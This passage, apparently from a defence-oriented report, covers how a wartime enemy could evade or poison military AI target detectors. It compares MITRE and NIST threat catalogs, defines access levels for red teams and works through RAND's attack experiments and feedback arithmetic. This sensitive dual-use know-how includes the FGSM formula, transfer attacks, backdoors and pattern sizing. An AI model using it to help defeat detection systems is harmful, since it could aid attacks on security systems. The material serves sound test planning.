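# What access a wartime enemy has to military AI: planning tests for evasion and data poisoning

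## How military AI finds targets and where an enemy can interfere

Armed forces use machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, to search images for possible targets. Satellites and drones take far more pictures than analysts can look at, so a program first marks the vehicles, launchers or ships it recognises, then passes their locations to people who decide what to do. The best-known system is the American Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme. According to UA.News' *US provides Saudi Arabia with AI targeting tool*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, Maven gathers satellite and drone feeds, flags possible missile launchers, tanks and convoys, and can work out how to strike them. Armed forces value such systems for their speed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS,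 reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed before.

An enemy can try to make a target-finding model fail through evasion or poisoning. Evasion means changing what a trained model receives so that it gives a wrong output. Poisoning means changing the data a model learns from so that the trained model misbehaves. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the US Department of Defense's rules for testing AI systems under operational conditions, also counts tampering with validation and test data as poisoning. This is sensible because corrupted test data can hide a model's faults.

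An enemy can attempt evasion or data poisoning without breaking into a network. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, ranks cyber intrusion as the most likely route to the AI. Its committee calls cyber defence the first line of protection, but also wants research on an enemy that never gets past the network's defences and instead uses camouflage, concealment and denial to mislead the model in training or in use. This enemy is harder to keep out because it owns most of what it manipulates.

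### One image, from the scene to the training set

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reviewed satellite images at a command post at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. An AI program had already scanned the images and proposed a target, a decommissioned tank. The soldiers agreed, and the system sent a message to a wheeled rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how the corps went on to develop Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. An enemy who owned such a tank would want to stop the system from targeting it.

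The enemy can interfere before an image is taken, because its soldiers choose where a tank stands, what colour it is, whether a net or a tree covers it, and what stands beside it. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies set out inflatable tanks across the Channel from Calais. According to *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), German reconnaissance mistook them for an invasion force because it matched shapes and markings to known patterns. An AI detector also matches patterns, and changes far too slight to fool a person can make it fail.

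A sensor then turns the scene into numbers. It may be an ordinary camera, an infrared imager that records heat, or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The enemy can put smoke in the way or beam energy into the receiver, but it cannot adjust the sensor's settings. Because orbits are predictable, the enemy may know roughly when a satellite will pass.

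The detector model then searches the image, draws a box around each candidate, assigns it a class such as "tank", and attaches a score, usually between 0 and 1. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the radar research, divides the job into two stages. Detection locates candidate regions in a large image, and classification assigns each one to a category. Testers need to measure the two stages separately, because the enemy gains whether the system overlooks a tank or finds it and labels it a lorry. An enemy outside the network can affect the detector only through the pixels, and ordinarily never learns what score its tank received.

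With video, a tracker links detections of the same object across frames into a track. A single satellite picture skips this step. The enemy can break the track by halting, turning, or driving under a bridge. Motion can also reveal a disguise. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) evaluates this idea on disguised drone boats by checking whether an object moves as its apparent class should. To pass this check, a boat disguised as a fishing vessel must also move like one, which makes its mission somewhat harder.

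Sensor fusion combines the outputs of several sensors into one judgement. A painted panel that confuses a camera may do nothing to a radar, so fusion should make the enemy's work harder, but testers need to measure by how much. For the civilian driving study *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), researchers built eight attacks on the camera and three on the radar, ran them against five fusion models, and measured how far the combined output degraded. A military tester could use the same procedure with attacks that a particular enemy could mount in the field.

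A person then decides whether to strike. The enemy has no access to the operator's screen, but every convincing false target it creates takes up review time, which may already be short. In Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional account by a group that monitors civilian harm, an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence and skips part of it. The story illustrates automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). UA.News, citing Deutsche Welle, reports that a human is supposed to verify each target before a strike but that this does not always happen.

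Two cases bear on this step, though neither involved enemy interference. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor says they were on their way home from work at an olive press; the US military rejected his claim of harm. This sequence alone doesn't show how much weight the commander gave the detection. On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, traces the strike partly to a database that still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard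 facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there by 2019, but recorded them in a system with no link to the targeting database. Humans kept final authority throughout, but the error still wasn't corrected before the strike. An enemy who planted an error early in the targeting process would be relying on a similar failure to correct it. It is unclear how often this would work, as the National Academies committee found that the effect of adversarial attacks on teams of humans and AI is poorly understood.

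Developers may also add the image, with its label, to the training data for the next version of the detector, so an enemy that controls the scene can influence training. If analysts mistook a decoy for a tank, the image goes in with a false label. If the enemy kept its newest vehicle under cover, the next detector will have no examples of it. The National Academies committee describes an unavoidable trade-off: retraining on operational data keeps a model current, but it also lets in whatever the enemy put in front of the sensors. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, describe a gradual version from network security, the "boiling frog" attack, in which an attacker shifts the data little by little so that no single change sets off an alarm. They urge developers to keep a chain of custody for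 data and labels.

### How a detector learns, and how to count its mistakes

Most detectors learn by supervised learning. People draw boxes around the objects in thousands of images and label each box. The model starts as a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, hundreds of millions in some cases. It produces a guess for an image, and a training program compares the guess with the human label and adjusts the values to reduce the error, repeating this until the guesses are good. The finished model has no concept of a tank beyond statistical associations between pixel patterns and labels. It usually gives sound answers for inputs that resemble the training images, but it can give almost any answer for other inputs. It may also give no warning, since current models cannot reliably recognise that an input lies outside what they learned from. The National Academies committee gives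 the example of a model with no training data from freezing weather, which will be inaccurate in freezing weather. An enemy can exploit this weakness by making its equipment look unlike anything in the training data, and covering it with a tarpaulin may sometimes be enough.

An enemy can also compute a pattern designed to fool the model. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published an explanation of adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes, sometimes invisible to a person, that make a model err. By 2018 Eykholt and colleagues had extended the idea from image files to physical objects, using stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. In both cases the researchers computed the changes with access to the model, and a wartime enemy may not have that access.

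Testers need names for the errors that result. A false negative is a real target that the detector misses. A false positive is a detection where there is no such target. Simple accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor summary, because nearly everything in a satellite picture is not a tank. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a good illustration in a terrorism predictor that always answers "no attack": it would be 99.99999 per cent accurate and useless. Two other measures do better. Precision is the share of detections that are correct:

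precision = true detections ÷ all detections

Recall is the share of real targets that the detector finds. For example, if an area has 60 tanks and the detector marks 50 objects as tanks, 40 of them correctly, its precision is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.80, and its recall is 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. The table adds two kinds of interference.

| Situation | True detections | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
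|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Enemy adds 30 decoys and the detector accepts all | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Enemy camouflage hides 20 of the 40 tanks found before | 20 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Decoys lower precision but do not change recall. Camouflage halves recall but lowers precision only modestly, and precision would not have changed at all if the detector had also lost half its false positives. A test report that gave only precision could therefore fail to show a very successful evasion.

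Both measures depend on the confidence threshold, the score below which the system discards a candidate. A lower threshold finds more tanks but also produces more false alarms. The right setting depends on the mission, and the National Academies committee suggests favouring precision when the system feeds a weapon and recall when it does surveillance. The threshold can also decide the outcome of an adversarial test. If camouflage lowers a tank's score from 0.90 to 0.45, the system misses the tank at a threshold of 0.50 but still detects it at 0.40. Decoys can also help the enemy here, because operators tired of false alarms may raise the threshold and miss some real tanks.

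### What a test can establish

Developmental testing checks whether a system's parts work as designed while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether the whole system does its job in realistic conditions, with the sort of people who will use it. For the cybersecurity part of such tests, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) calls for representative users and an operationally representative environment, which may include maintainers and the help desk. Testing the whole system matters because, as CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, cautions, technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a detector that misses a tank in one frame may catch it in the next, and a detector with excellent scores may still overwhelm its operators.

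A red team is a group that plays the enemy, with permission, to find weaknesses before a real enemy does. The National Academies committee proposes that the red team discover possible attacks and their likely effects, and that testers then check the system against them. These tests cover only attacks that someone has thought of. A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger that the attacker has chosen and a wrong output. The committee considers it intractable to test for every backdoor, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

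The Department of Defense's 2024 manual requires testers to keep an independent set of data that developers never receive and that includes examples unlike the training data. It also requires live-fire testing of AI systems to include poisoning and evasion. It does not specify how much access the simulated attacker should have.

That omission can completely change what a result means. In an invented example, a detector finds 90 of 100 vehicles when nobody interferes. One red team receives a full copy of the model and uses it to compute a pattern that cuts the count to 20. Another receives only photographs of the vehicles and a budget for paint, and cuts the count to 80. The first result estimates the damage if the enemy has stolen or captured the model, and the second estimates the damage if the enemy has never had access to it. A commander who hears only that the detector "fell to 20 under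 attack" cannot tell which case was tested. Levels of access between these two would give other numbers.

The National Academies committee found that existing research concentrates on attacks that require unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But according to the same chapter, an attack designed on an accessible model sometimes works on an inaccessible one. The planner therefore cannot simply assume that the enemy knows everything or nothing, and has to write an access statement, which sets out what the enemy can touch, know, observe and repeat for the particular system and enemy. The statement needs revising as the war goes on because the enemy will react to the system's successes. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists adversary responses among the causes of drift, the decline of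 a model's performance as conditions change.

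## What civilian threat catalogs assume about access

A planner writing an access statement can start from two published lists of attacks on AI. *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalog of attack techniques and case studies from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE still updates it, and the latest release is 2026.07. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

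Both lists draw most of their examples from civilian systems such as spam filters, malware scanners, cloud services and face recognition. Someone attacking one of those can often sign up as a customer, send it inputs and see the outputs. A wartime enemy can't get access this way to the drones searching for its tanks.

### What each catalog lists

Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. Four are control over training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and test data, which here includes the inputs a model receives after deployment. The fifth is query access, the ability to submit inputs and read back a predicted label or a confidence score. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction under which the attacker can change training examples but cannot choose their labels.

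Physical access is not among the six capabilities. Attacks with real objects appear under evasion, with examples such as printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, so a planner would have to classify a painted tank under control of test data. Vassilev's slides on the field omit that category and list only control over the training set, the model and the source code, plus query access, so a planner using them would have no category for the tank.

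The kinds of access in MITRE's catalog include full access, where the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, access through an application programming interface (API), access through a product that contains the model, and Physical Environment Access, where the attacker can influence the model from the place where it gathers its data. The catalog lists poisoned data, altered models and compromised software as separate techniques. It grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, and it grades API access as realized and physical access as demonstrated. Its cases are mostly civilian, so a planner who used these grades to rank threats to a drone would probably put API access and physical access in the wrong order.

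The last column of the table gives a judgement about an enemy that has not broken into the network.

| Capability | Where it appears | Who has it in civilian life | Would a wartime enemy have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Both catalogs | Any customer of a cloud service | No, unless it captures a working device or can buy the same model |
| Control of the scene | Physical access in MITRE; part of test data in Vassilev and colleagues | A person in front of a camera | Yes, every day |
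| Training-data control | Both catalogs | Anyone whose files or web pages a developer collects | In part: it supplies scenes, but not files or labels |
| Model control | Both catalogs | A supplier of ready-made models | Only through a supplier |
| Source-code control | Both catalogs | A contributor to a shared software library | Only through a shared library or a supplier |
| Full knowledge of the model | Both catalogs | An insider, or a user whose device holds the model | Only after theft or capture |

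Query access differs most between civilian and wartime settings. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's workings, the most practical kind because they use interfaces that are open for normal use. The attacker submits an image, reads the score, alters the image slightly and submits it again. Some methods need only the final label. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

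A program can easily send 1,000 queries to a cloud service, but a tank crew gets its answers one at a time. If one drone passed overhead each day, and the crew could always tell whether it had recognised the tank, 1,000 answers would take almost three years. Usually the crew couldn't tell, because a drone that flies on may have missed the tank, recorded it for someone else, or run short of fuel. If the drone attacks, it may destroy the tank and prevent further tests.

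The enemy might still find another way to query the model. MITRE points out that many systems rely on the same models and therefore share their vulnerabilities. If an army builds on a commercial model, its enemy can practise on the original. A captured drone may also have the model on board. MITRE records a loosely comparable civilian exercise from 2025, in which researchers at Skyld gained white-box (full) access to proprietary model files from the Google Photos app for Android. Military hardware may protect its files better or erase them, so the planner should ask the engineers how hard extraction would be rather than assume it is easy or hard.

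Vassilev and colleagues use "black box" for an attacker with minimal knowledge, who may or may not be able to query the model. "Gray box" covers everything between that and full knowledge, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. A red team told to run a black-box test will reasonably ask for an interface, so it helps to keep a fourth term, "hidden box", for an attacker who has no interface and must infer the model's behaviour from outside.

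The catalogs' assumptions about access to training data are a closer match for wartime. A civilian attacker can poison the data by publishing something that developers will collect, for example by buying expired web domains that a public dataset still links to. An enemy in the field can only put objects in front of the opponent's cameras, and the opponent's analysts then choose the labels, so the label limit applies here too. Vassilev and colleagues consider this limit a more realistic assumption, though backdoors under it typically take more poisoned examples. They give the example of malware, where attackers submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software or some other outside process assigns the label. A planner can use the category almost unchanged, provided the red team supplies scenes and never edits the dataset.

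Control of the source code or the model depends on the supply chain. In December 2022, according to MITRE, an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. For five days, people who used the standard installer to get PyTorch's pre-release edition on Linux received the malicious version. A hostile state could try the same against a military developer that uses public libraries, but it would have to act before the developer froze the software, possibly long before the war.

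Some wartime methods have no obvious place in the NIST scheme. Vassilev and colleagues describe three ways to deny people the use of a predictive system: poisoning its data, altering the model, and sending it queries that waste its time and energy. An enemy that blinds a sensor with smoke or a jammer uses none of them. MITRE's entry on physical countermeasures comes closer, since it covers tools that degrade a sensor, but its examples are laser pointers and light bulbs.

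### Copying an entry into a test plan

Suppose a planner copies the MITRE entry "Black-Box Optimization" into the test plan for a strike drone. The entry assumes that the attacker has API access, so the engineers build an interface for the red team. The team submits thousands of altered pictures, checks the scores, and after a week has a pattern that hides most of the vehicles from the detector. The commander learns how the detector performs against an attacker who can query it at will, but very little about how it would perform against an enemy who can't.

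Assuming that the enemy can query the model may also lead to the wrong fix. The developer of a cloud service would limit each user's queries and monitor for suspicious ones, but neither measure protects a drone that takes no queries. The red team would also spend its time on digital attacks and never test physical evasion, such as parking a vehicle under a tree.

A query test of a drone represents neither the worst case nor the likely one, unless the access statement says that the enemy may have captured a drone it can run but not open. A worst-case test should give the red team the whole model. Vassilev and colleagues cite the need to test the worst case as the reason for studying white-box attacks, which assume more knowledge than most real attackers have.

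A neighbouring entry, "Black-Box Transfer", needs less rewriting. The attacker trains one or more surrogate models to stand in for the model it cannot reach, and designs a pattern to fool them. If the surrogates are similar enough to the real model, the pattern should fool that too. MITRE adds that an attacker with API access may check the result and improve it. The planner only needs to remove that step. The red team then works from public photographs and its own models, and doesn't learn whether its pattern works until the drone flies over it.

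"Physical Environment Access" does apply in war, because an enemy controls the place where the drone gathers its data. But the three-sentence entry doesn't specify a sensor, distance or weather, and it describes physical attacks as modified versions of attacks designed for digital access. A red team that took this literally would start from a computed pattern, tape a print of it to a vehicle in a hangar and photograph it from ten metres. This would test only whether the print works under those conditions. The team would never test a tarpaulin, because it isn't adapted from a digital attack.

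The planner therefore has to add the conditions. Vassilev and colleagues' account of ShapeShifter, an attack on object detectors, is a useful start. They explain that a detector is harder to fool than an image classifier because the attacker must fool it in many candidate boxes of different sizes. The pattern must also work despite changes in viewing distance, angle and lighting, and despite the limits of the camera. For a drone or satellite, the planner would add altitude, haze, dirt on the vehicle and sensor type.

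MITRE's companion catalog of defensive techniques has a page for the same entry, *Physical Environment Access*, but the page lists no artifacts yet. The catalog uses artifacts to connect attacks with countermeasures, so MITRE offers little on defences here.

### The physical cases are mostly about faces

Case studies could make up for a thin entry, but several of MITRE's best-known physical ones concern face recognition. In one, two people in China used a camera hijack to get past the face check on a Shanghai tax system and collected $77 million with false invoices. In another, MITRE's red team used physical countermeasures to make a commercial face identification service pick the wrong person. In a third, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake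 driving licences, then wore the matching wig for the selfie required by the identity service ID.me.

These attackers faced a camera designed to photograph a willing subject at close range. The case descriptions mention no long distances, bad weather or moving platforms. The NIST examples from Vassilev and colleagues include outdoor attacks, such as the road-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues and altered images that made autonomous vehicles swerve into the oncoming lane. These conditions are closer to those of a battlefield, but a car's camera captures a sign from tens of metres away, while a satellite photographs a tank from hundreds of kilometres up.

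A wartime enemy gets fewer attempts to fool a system than a fraudster does and learns less from each one. ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to Vassilev and colleagues, and most people who fail such a check can try again. A crew whose camouflage fails may lose its vehicle, and the survivors may not know what gave them away. But the enemy has an army's budget and can camouflage many vehicles at once. DARPA's SABER programme, which aims to build red teams for battlefield AI, deals with field conditions of this kind.

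### What an intruder would do instead

The network entries apply in wartime too, because states at war break into each other's networks and recruit insiders. The National Academies committee ranked cyber intrusion as the most likely route to an Air Force AI system, and civilian cases show how an intruder might get in. MITRE describes how Clearview AI, a face recognition company, left its code repository open to anyone who registered an account. An outside researcher found credentials there, along with keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 exposed registries, the stores from which organisations install packaged software. About 70 per cent of them let outsiders write as well as read, and they held over 1,000 distinct AI models. A military network should be more secure than this, but any large organisation can make the same mistakes,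 such as a bad setting or a key left in a file.

Evasion is hard because the attacker must work through the scene and the sensor. An intruder who can write to the targeting database can delete a launcher, move its coordinates or relabel it as a lorry without computing anything against the detector. One who can only read the database can warn the units on the list. The Minab school strike is a reminder that one wrong record can contribute to a disaster without any attack on the model. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues leaves ordinary cyberattacks, such as these database intrusions, to other taxonomies, so a planner who consulted only that document would miss them.

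There is some evidence that real attackers prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image classifier had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by optimisation. They were criminals working from outside the system, so the study is weaker evidence of how intruders in a military network would behave.

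An intruder may still have reasons to attack the model. A launcher the intruder deletes can reappear with the next satellite picture, and an analyst may notice the gap. A backdoor is harder to spot, and MITRE says the effect of poisoned data may persist after the intruder loses access to the data. That would suit an enemy who gains access in peacetime and expects to lose it when the war starts. It is hard to judge from public cases how often these advantages outweigh the ease of other options.

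The access statement should therefore describe the intruder and the outsider separately, since they call for different tests. Cybersecurity testers can cover the intruder, with the database and the operators' accounts in scope as well as the model, and a field team can cover the outsider. If the intruder copies the model, the enemy can also use it to prepare attacks from outside. It can compute patterns against the real detector for months after the defenders have closed the breach, and no one will see the queries. MITRE adds that an attacker may verify an attack once and use it against many devices running the same model, so one theft could give the enemy white-box knowledge of the model on every drone in a fleet.

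## Writing down what the enemy can touch, know, observe and repeat

An access statement describes what the enemy can physically change, what it knows about the model, the sensors and the training data, whether it can see if an attack worked, and how many attempts and how much time it has. An enemy can have extensive access of one kind and little of another. For example, it may hold a stolen copy of the model but be able to change only the paint on its trucks, or it may control every object on a road but know nothing about the software monitoring it.

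### What each question covers

A planner can work out what the enemy can touch by following the data from the scene to the model. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), prepared for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, marks eight points where an attacker could interfere with a system that has several sensors. An enemy outside the network can stage scenes that end up in the training data, put a patch or a backdoor trigger in view, and interfere directly with the sensors. With a strong transmitter, it might also corrupt the feed from the sensors or degrade the one into the running model. Entering the database or altering the model requires an intrusion, and probing the model for its secrets requires an intrusion or a captured device.

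For each thing the enemy can touch, the planner should also write down what the enemy can't control. An enemy crew can repaint its truck overnight, but it can't choose the height or angle from which a drone will see it. The crew can also stage a misleading scene, but it can't make its opponent train on the pictures. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for bidders, says the programme will test poisoned data but does not guarantee that the defending team will retrain on it.

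The planner should list exactly what the enemy knows, because "knows the model" can mean many things. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven published defences, lists the architecture (how the network's layers fit together), the weights (its adjustable values), the training algorithm, the training data, any randomness at the time of use, and whether the attacker may query the model and what kind of answer comes back. For a military system, the planner should add the sensors, the usual search height, the confidence threshold and how often the developers retrain the model.

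Observation here means the feedback an enemy gets on its attacks. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023, *SoK*) surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and separated attackers who can query the target from those who can't. They also graded the replies, from a bare label up to confidence scores for every class. A truck crew watching a drone gets feedback that doesn't fit this scale, because the drone may fly on for reasons unrelated to its detector.

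How often the enemy can repeat an attack depends partly on how fast the defender reacts. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND report, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues estimate that a defender needs days to weeks to develop a software patch or a new tactic, hours to install an update, and weeks to train its people. They give no typical time for noticing the attack, since that depends on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Evasion is especially hard to notice because it produces a missing detection, which nobody reviews. Until the defender notices, the enemy can use the same trick on every truck it owns. Afterwards, developers can often make the trick useless by retraining the model on examples of it.

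*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that artificially capping an attacker's computing power makes no sense, and a state at war can leave computers running for months. The planner should therefore limit the number of field trials the enemy is assumed to run, since each one uses fuel and paint and may destroy a truck.

### Four levels of access

DARPA plans to test systems under white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), groups the last three as "reduced access threat models". The solicitation defines twelve terms in a table, but none of the four access levels.

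Published definitions of "black box" differ on whether the attacker can query the model. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, part of the documentation for an adversarial testing library, allows queries, while Zhang and colleagues use the term for an attacker with no access at all. The definitions below separate these two cases.

| Level | What the attacker has | How a wartime enemy could get it |
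|---|---|---|
| White box | The whole model, including its parameters and any processing of the image beforehand | Theft, or a captured drone whose memory it can read |
| Gray box | Some inside knowledge, such as the training data or the architecture, but not the parameters | A leak, or confirmation of which public model the developers started from |
| Black box | No inside knowledge, but the ability to submit inputs and read outputs | A captured drone that still runs but stays sealed |
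| Hidden box | Neither inside knowledge nor queries, so it must infer the model's behaviour from outside | No special effort: this is the ordinary position of an enemy on the ground |

Researchers have studied settings close to hidden-box access under other names, but they give the attacker different resources. In the "no-box" setting of *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the attacker cannot see the training data or the model's outputs, and has only a limited number of pictures that the model would probably get right. The attacker in *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) has a representative dataset and knows the general family of models. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls its attacker "blind" but gives it labelled data that follow the same distribution as the target's training data. An army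 can photograph its own trucks, but it has to guess how closely its pictures resemble the opponent's. The planner should therefore state what data a hidden-box red team may use.

A captured drone is another reason to keep the itemised list alongside the level. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the model on its own hardware, but with the parameters protected inside an encrypted part of the processor. This attacker can send the model as many images as it likes but cannot read the parameters. An enemy who captured a drone protected this way could try thousands of painted panels in a workshop while knowing less about the training data than a gray-box attacker does.

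### RAND's experiment on the value of knowledge

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much inside knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small neural network, which they called Blue's model, on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 colour pictures. Each picture is 32 pixels square and shows one of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. The network classified 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it as "Red", with five different amounts of knowledge.

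Red used the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in their 2014 paper. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether a higher or a lower value would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, L is the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), ∇ₓL is the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel, and ε is the size of the shift. The attacker needs access to a model's internals to calculate the shifts. When Red didn't have Blue's model, it trained a surrogate, computed the shifts on that, and relied on transfer to Blue's model. Red altered 10,000 pictures that Blue's model had never seen. When Red lacked information, the researchers assumed that it guessed wrong.

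| What Red knew | Fall in Blue's accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| The complete model | 65 | 8 |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10 |
| Training data only | 57 | 16 |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15 |
| Neither | 55 | 18 |

Zhang and colleagues call the last row a black-box attack, but Red made no queries, so Red had hidden-box access under the definitions above. The attack still did about 85 per cent of the damage that full knowledge allowed. The researchers repeated it after heavily blurring Red's training pictures, to imitate an enemy with a different camera, and it lost only 2 points.

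The curve is very flat, which suggests that keeping a model's design secret gives little protection against an attacker who can alter the input freely. Even the uninformed attack left Blue's model not much better than random guessing, which would be right 10 per cent of the time with ten classes.

There are several reasons not to expect the same flat curve on a battlefield. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that Red's surrogate was very similar to Blue's model. An enemy collecting its own pictures of trucks, on other roads and in other seasons, would probably build a less similar surrogate. The attack method may also have flattened the curve, because it takes only one step. Stronger methods take many small steps and usually do more damage to a model the attacker can open, so 65 points may understate the value of full knowledge. Blue's model was also weak,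 because the researchers chose a simple network they could train quickly. The gap between 57 and 58 points is too small to show whether training data or architecture is worth more to an attacker. The researchers warn that results will vary and recommend that the Department of Defense run similar studies on its production models.

The experiment was also unrealistic about what Red could touch. Red changed every pixel, including the background, by exactly the amount it had calculated. The small size of the CIFAR-10 pictures is less of a problem than it seems, because if the ground sample distance (the width of ground covered by one image pixel) is 25 centimetres, a truck eight metres long is also 32 pixels long. But the truck's owner controls only the pixels that fall on the truck, and only through paint or fabric. The camera blends everything within each 25-centimetre square into one value,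 and sunlight and dust also change that value. The detector must also find the truck in a video frame of about two million pixels, whereas a CIFAR-10 classifier receives a picture that one object already fills.

Physical conditions can matter more than knowledge. In a drone trial for the same report, Red knew everything about the detectors, but its printed patches still stopped working above about 100 feet. DARPA treats earlier laboratory results as an upper bound and considers it an open question whether attacks reach that bound in practice. A planner shouldn't multiply a white-box field result by 0.85, the ratio from the CIFAR-10 experiment, and use the result as a hidden-box estimate.

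### Where an enemy gets its knowledge

Much of what an enemy needs is public. Zhang and colleagues trained detectors on xView and Cars Overhead with Context, two open sets of overhead images, and an enemy could train surrogates on the same files. The US Air Force Research Laboratory has published MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Public base models, already trained on general images, also help an enemy that guesses which one the developers adapted. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues thought an enemy could be almost certain that an image recognition system used a convolutional network, then the standard design. That guess is less safe now because many newer detectors use another design, the transformer.

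Buyers and sellers give away more information. DARPA disclosed in its solicitation that the drones in its tests will probably carry only optical and thermal sensors. It also told bidders they could assume graphics processors and a small model on board. Those are test drones, and DARPA had good reason to tell bidders about them, but armies also publish tenders for operational drones, and manufacturers print camera resolutions in their brochures.

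A wreck can fill in details even if the enemy never reads its memory. The lens and the image sensor determine the ground sample distance at any height:

ground sample distance = height × width of one sensor pixel ÷ focal length

At a height of 300 metres, a sensor with pixels 5 micrometres wide behind a 6-millimetre lens covers 25 centimetres of ground per pixel. An enemy who knows these figures can work out how large a pattern has to be for the camera to register it, which may be more useful than knowing the model's architecture.

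The enemy can also study what gets hit. After enough losses, it will know which of its trucks the drones attack, at what time of day, and whether nets seem to help. It learns less this way than it would by querying the model, because even an attacker who receives only a label gets a prompt and true answer about a picture of its own choosing. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) designed attacks for when the attacker has few queries, sees only part of the output, or receives only a label. They fooled a classifier for ImageNet, a large public image collection, under these limits, and also attacked Google's commercial image recognition service.

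A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that drones attack 60 per cent of the plain trucks they fly over, and that a new pattern would cut this to 40 per cent. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of overflights the enemy needs for each kind of truck, if it wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94

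The enemy would need about 190 overflights to learn whether one pattern works, and it would have to notice every drone that flew on without attacking. The two groups of trucks would also have to use similar roads in similar weather. Testing a net that cut the attack rate from 60 to 10 per cent would take only about 11 overflights for each kind of truck. The enemy can therefore use battlefield feedback to find crude methods with large effects, but the feedback is too slow for refining a computed pattern step by step. It would have to do most of that refining at home, on surrogates or on a captured drone.

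The side using the detector can improve this feedback by accident. If it publishes strike videos that show the boxes the detector drew, the enemy learns what the model recognised and from what distance. Prisoners and intercepted radio traffic may also reveal what operators saw on their screens.

### A statement for a strike drone

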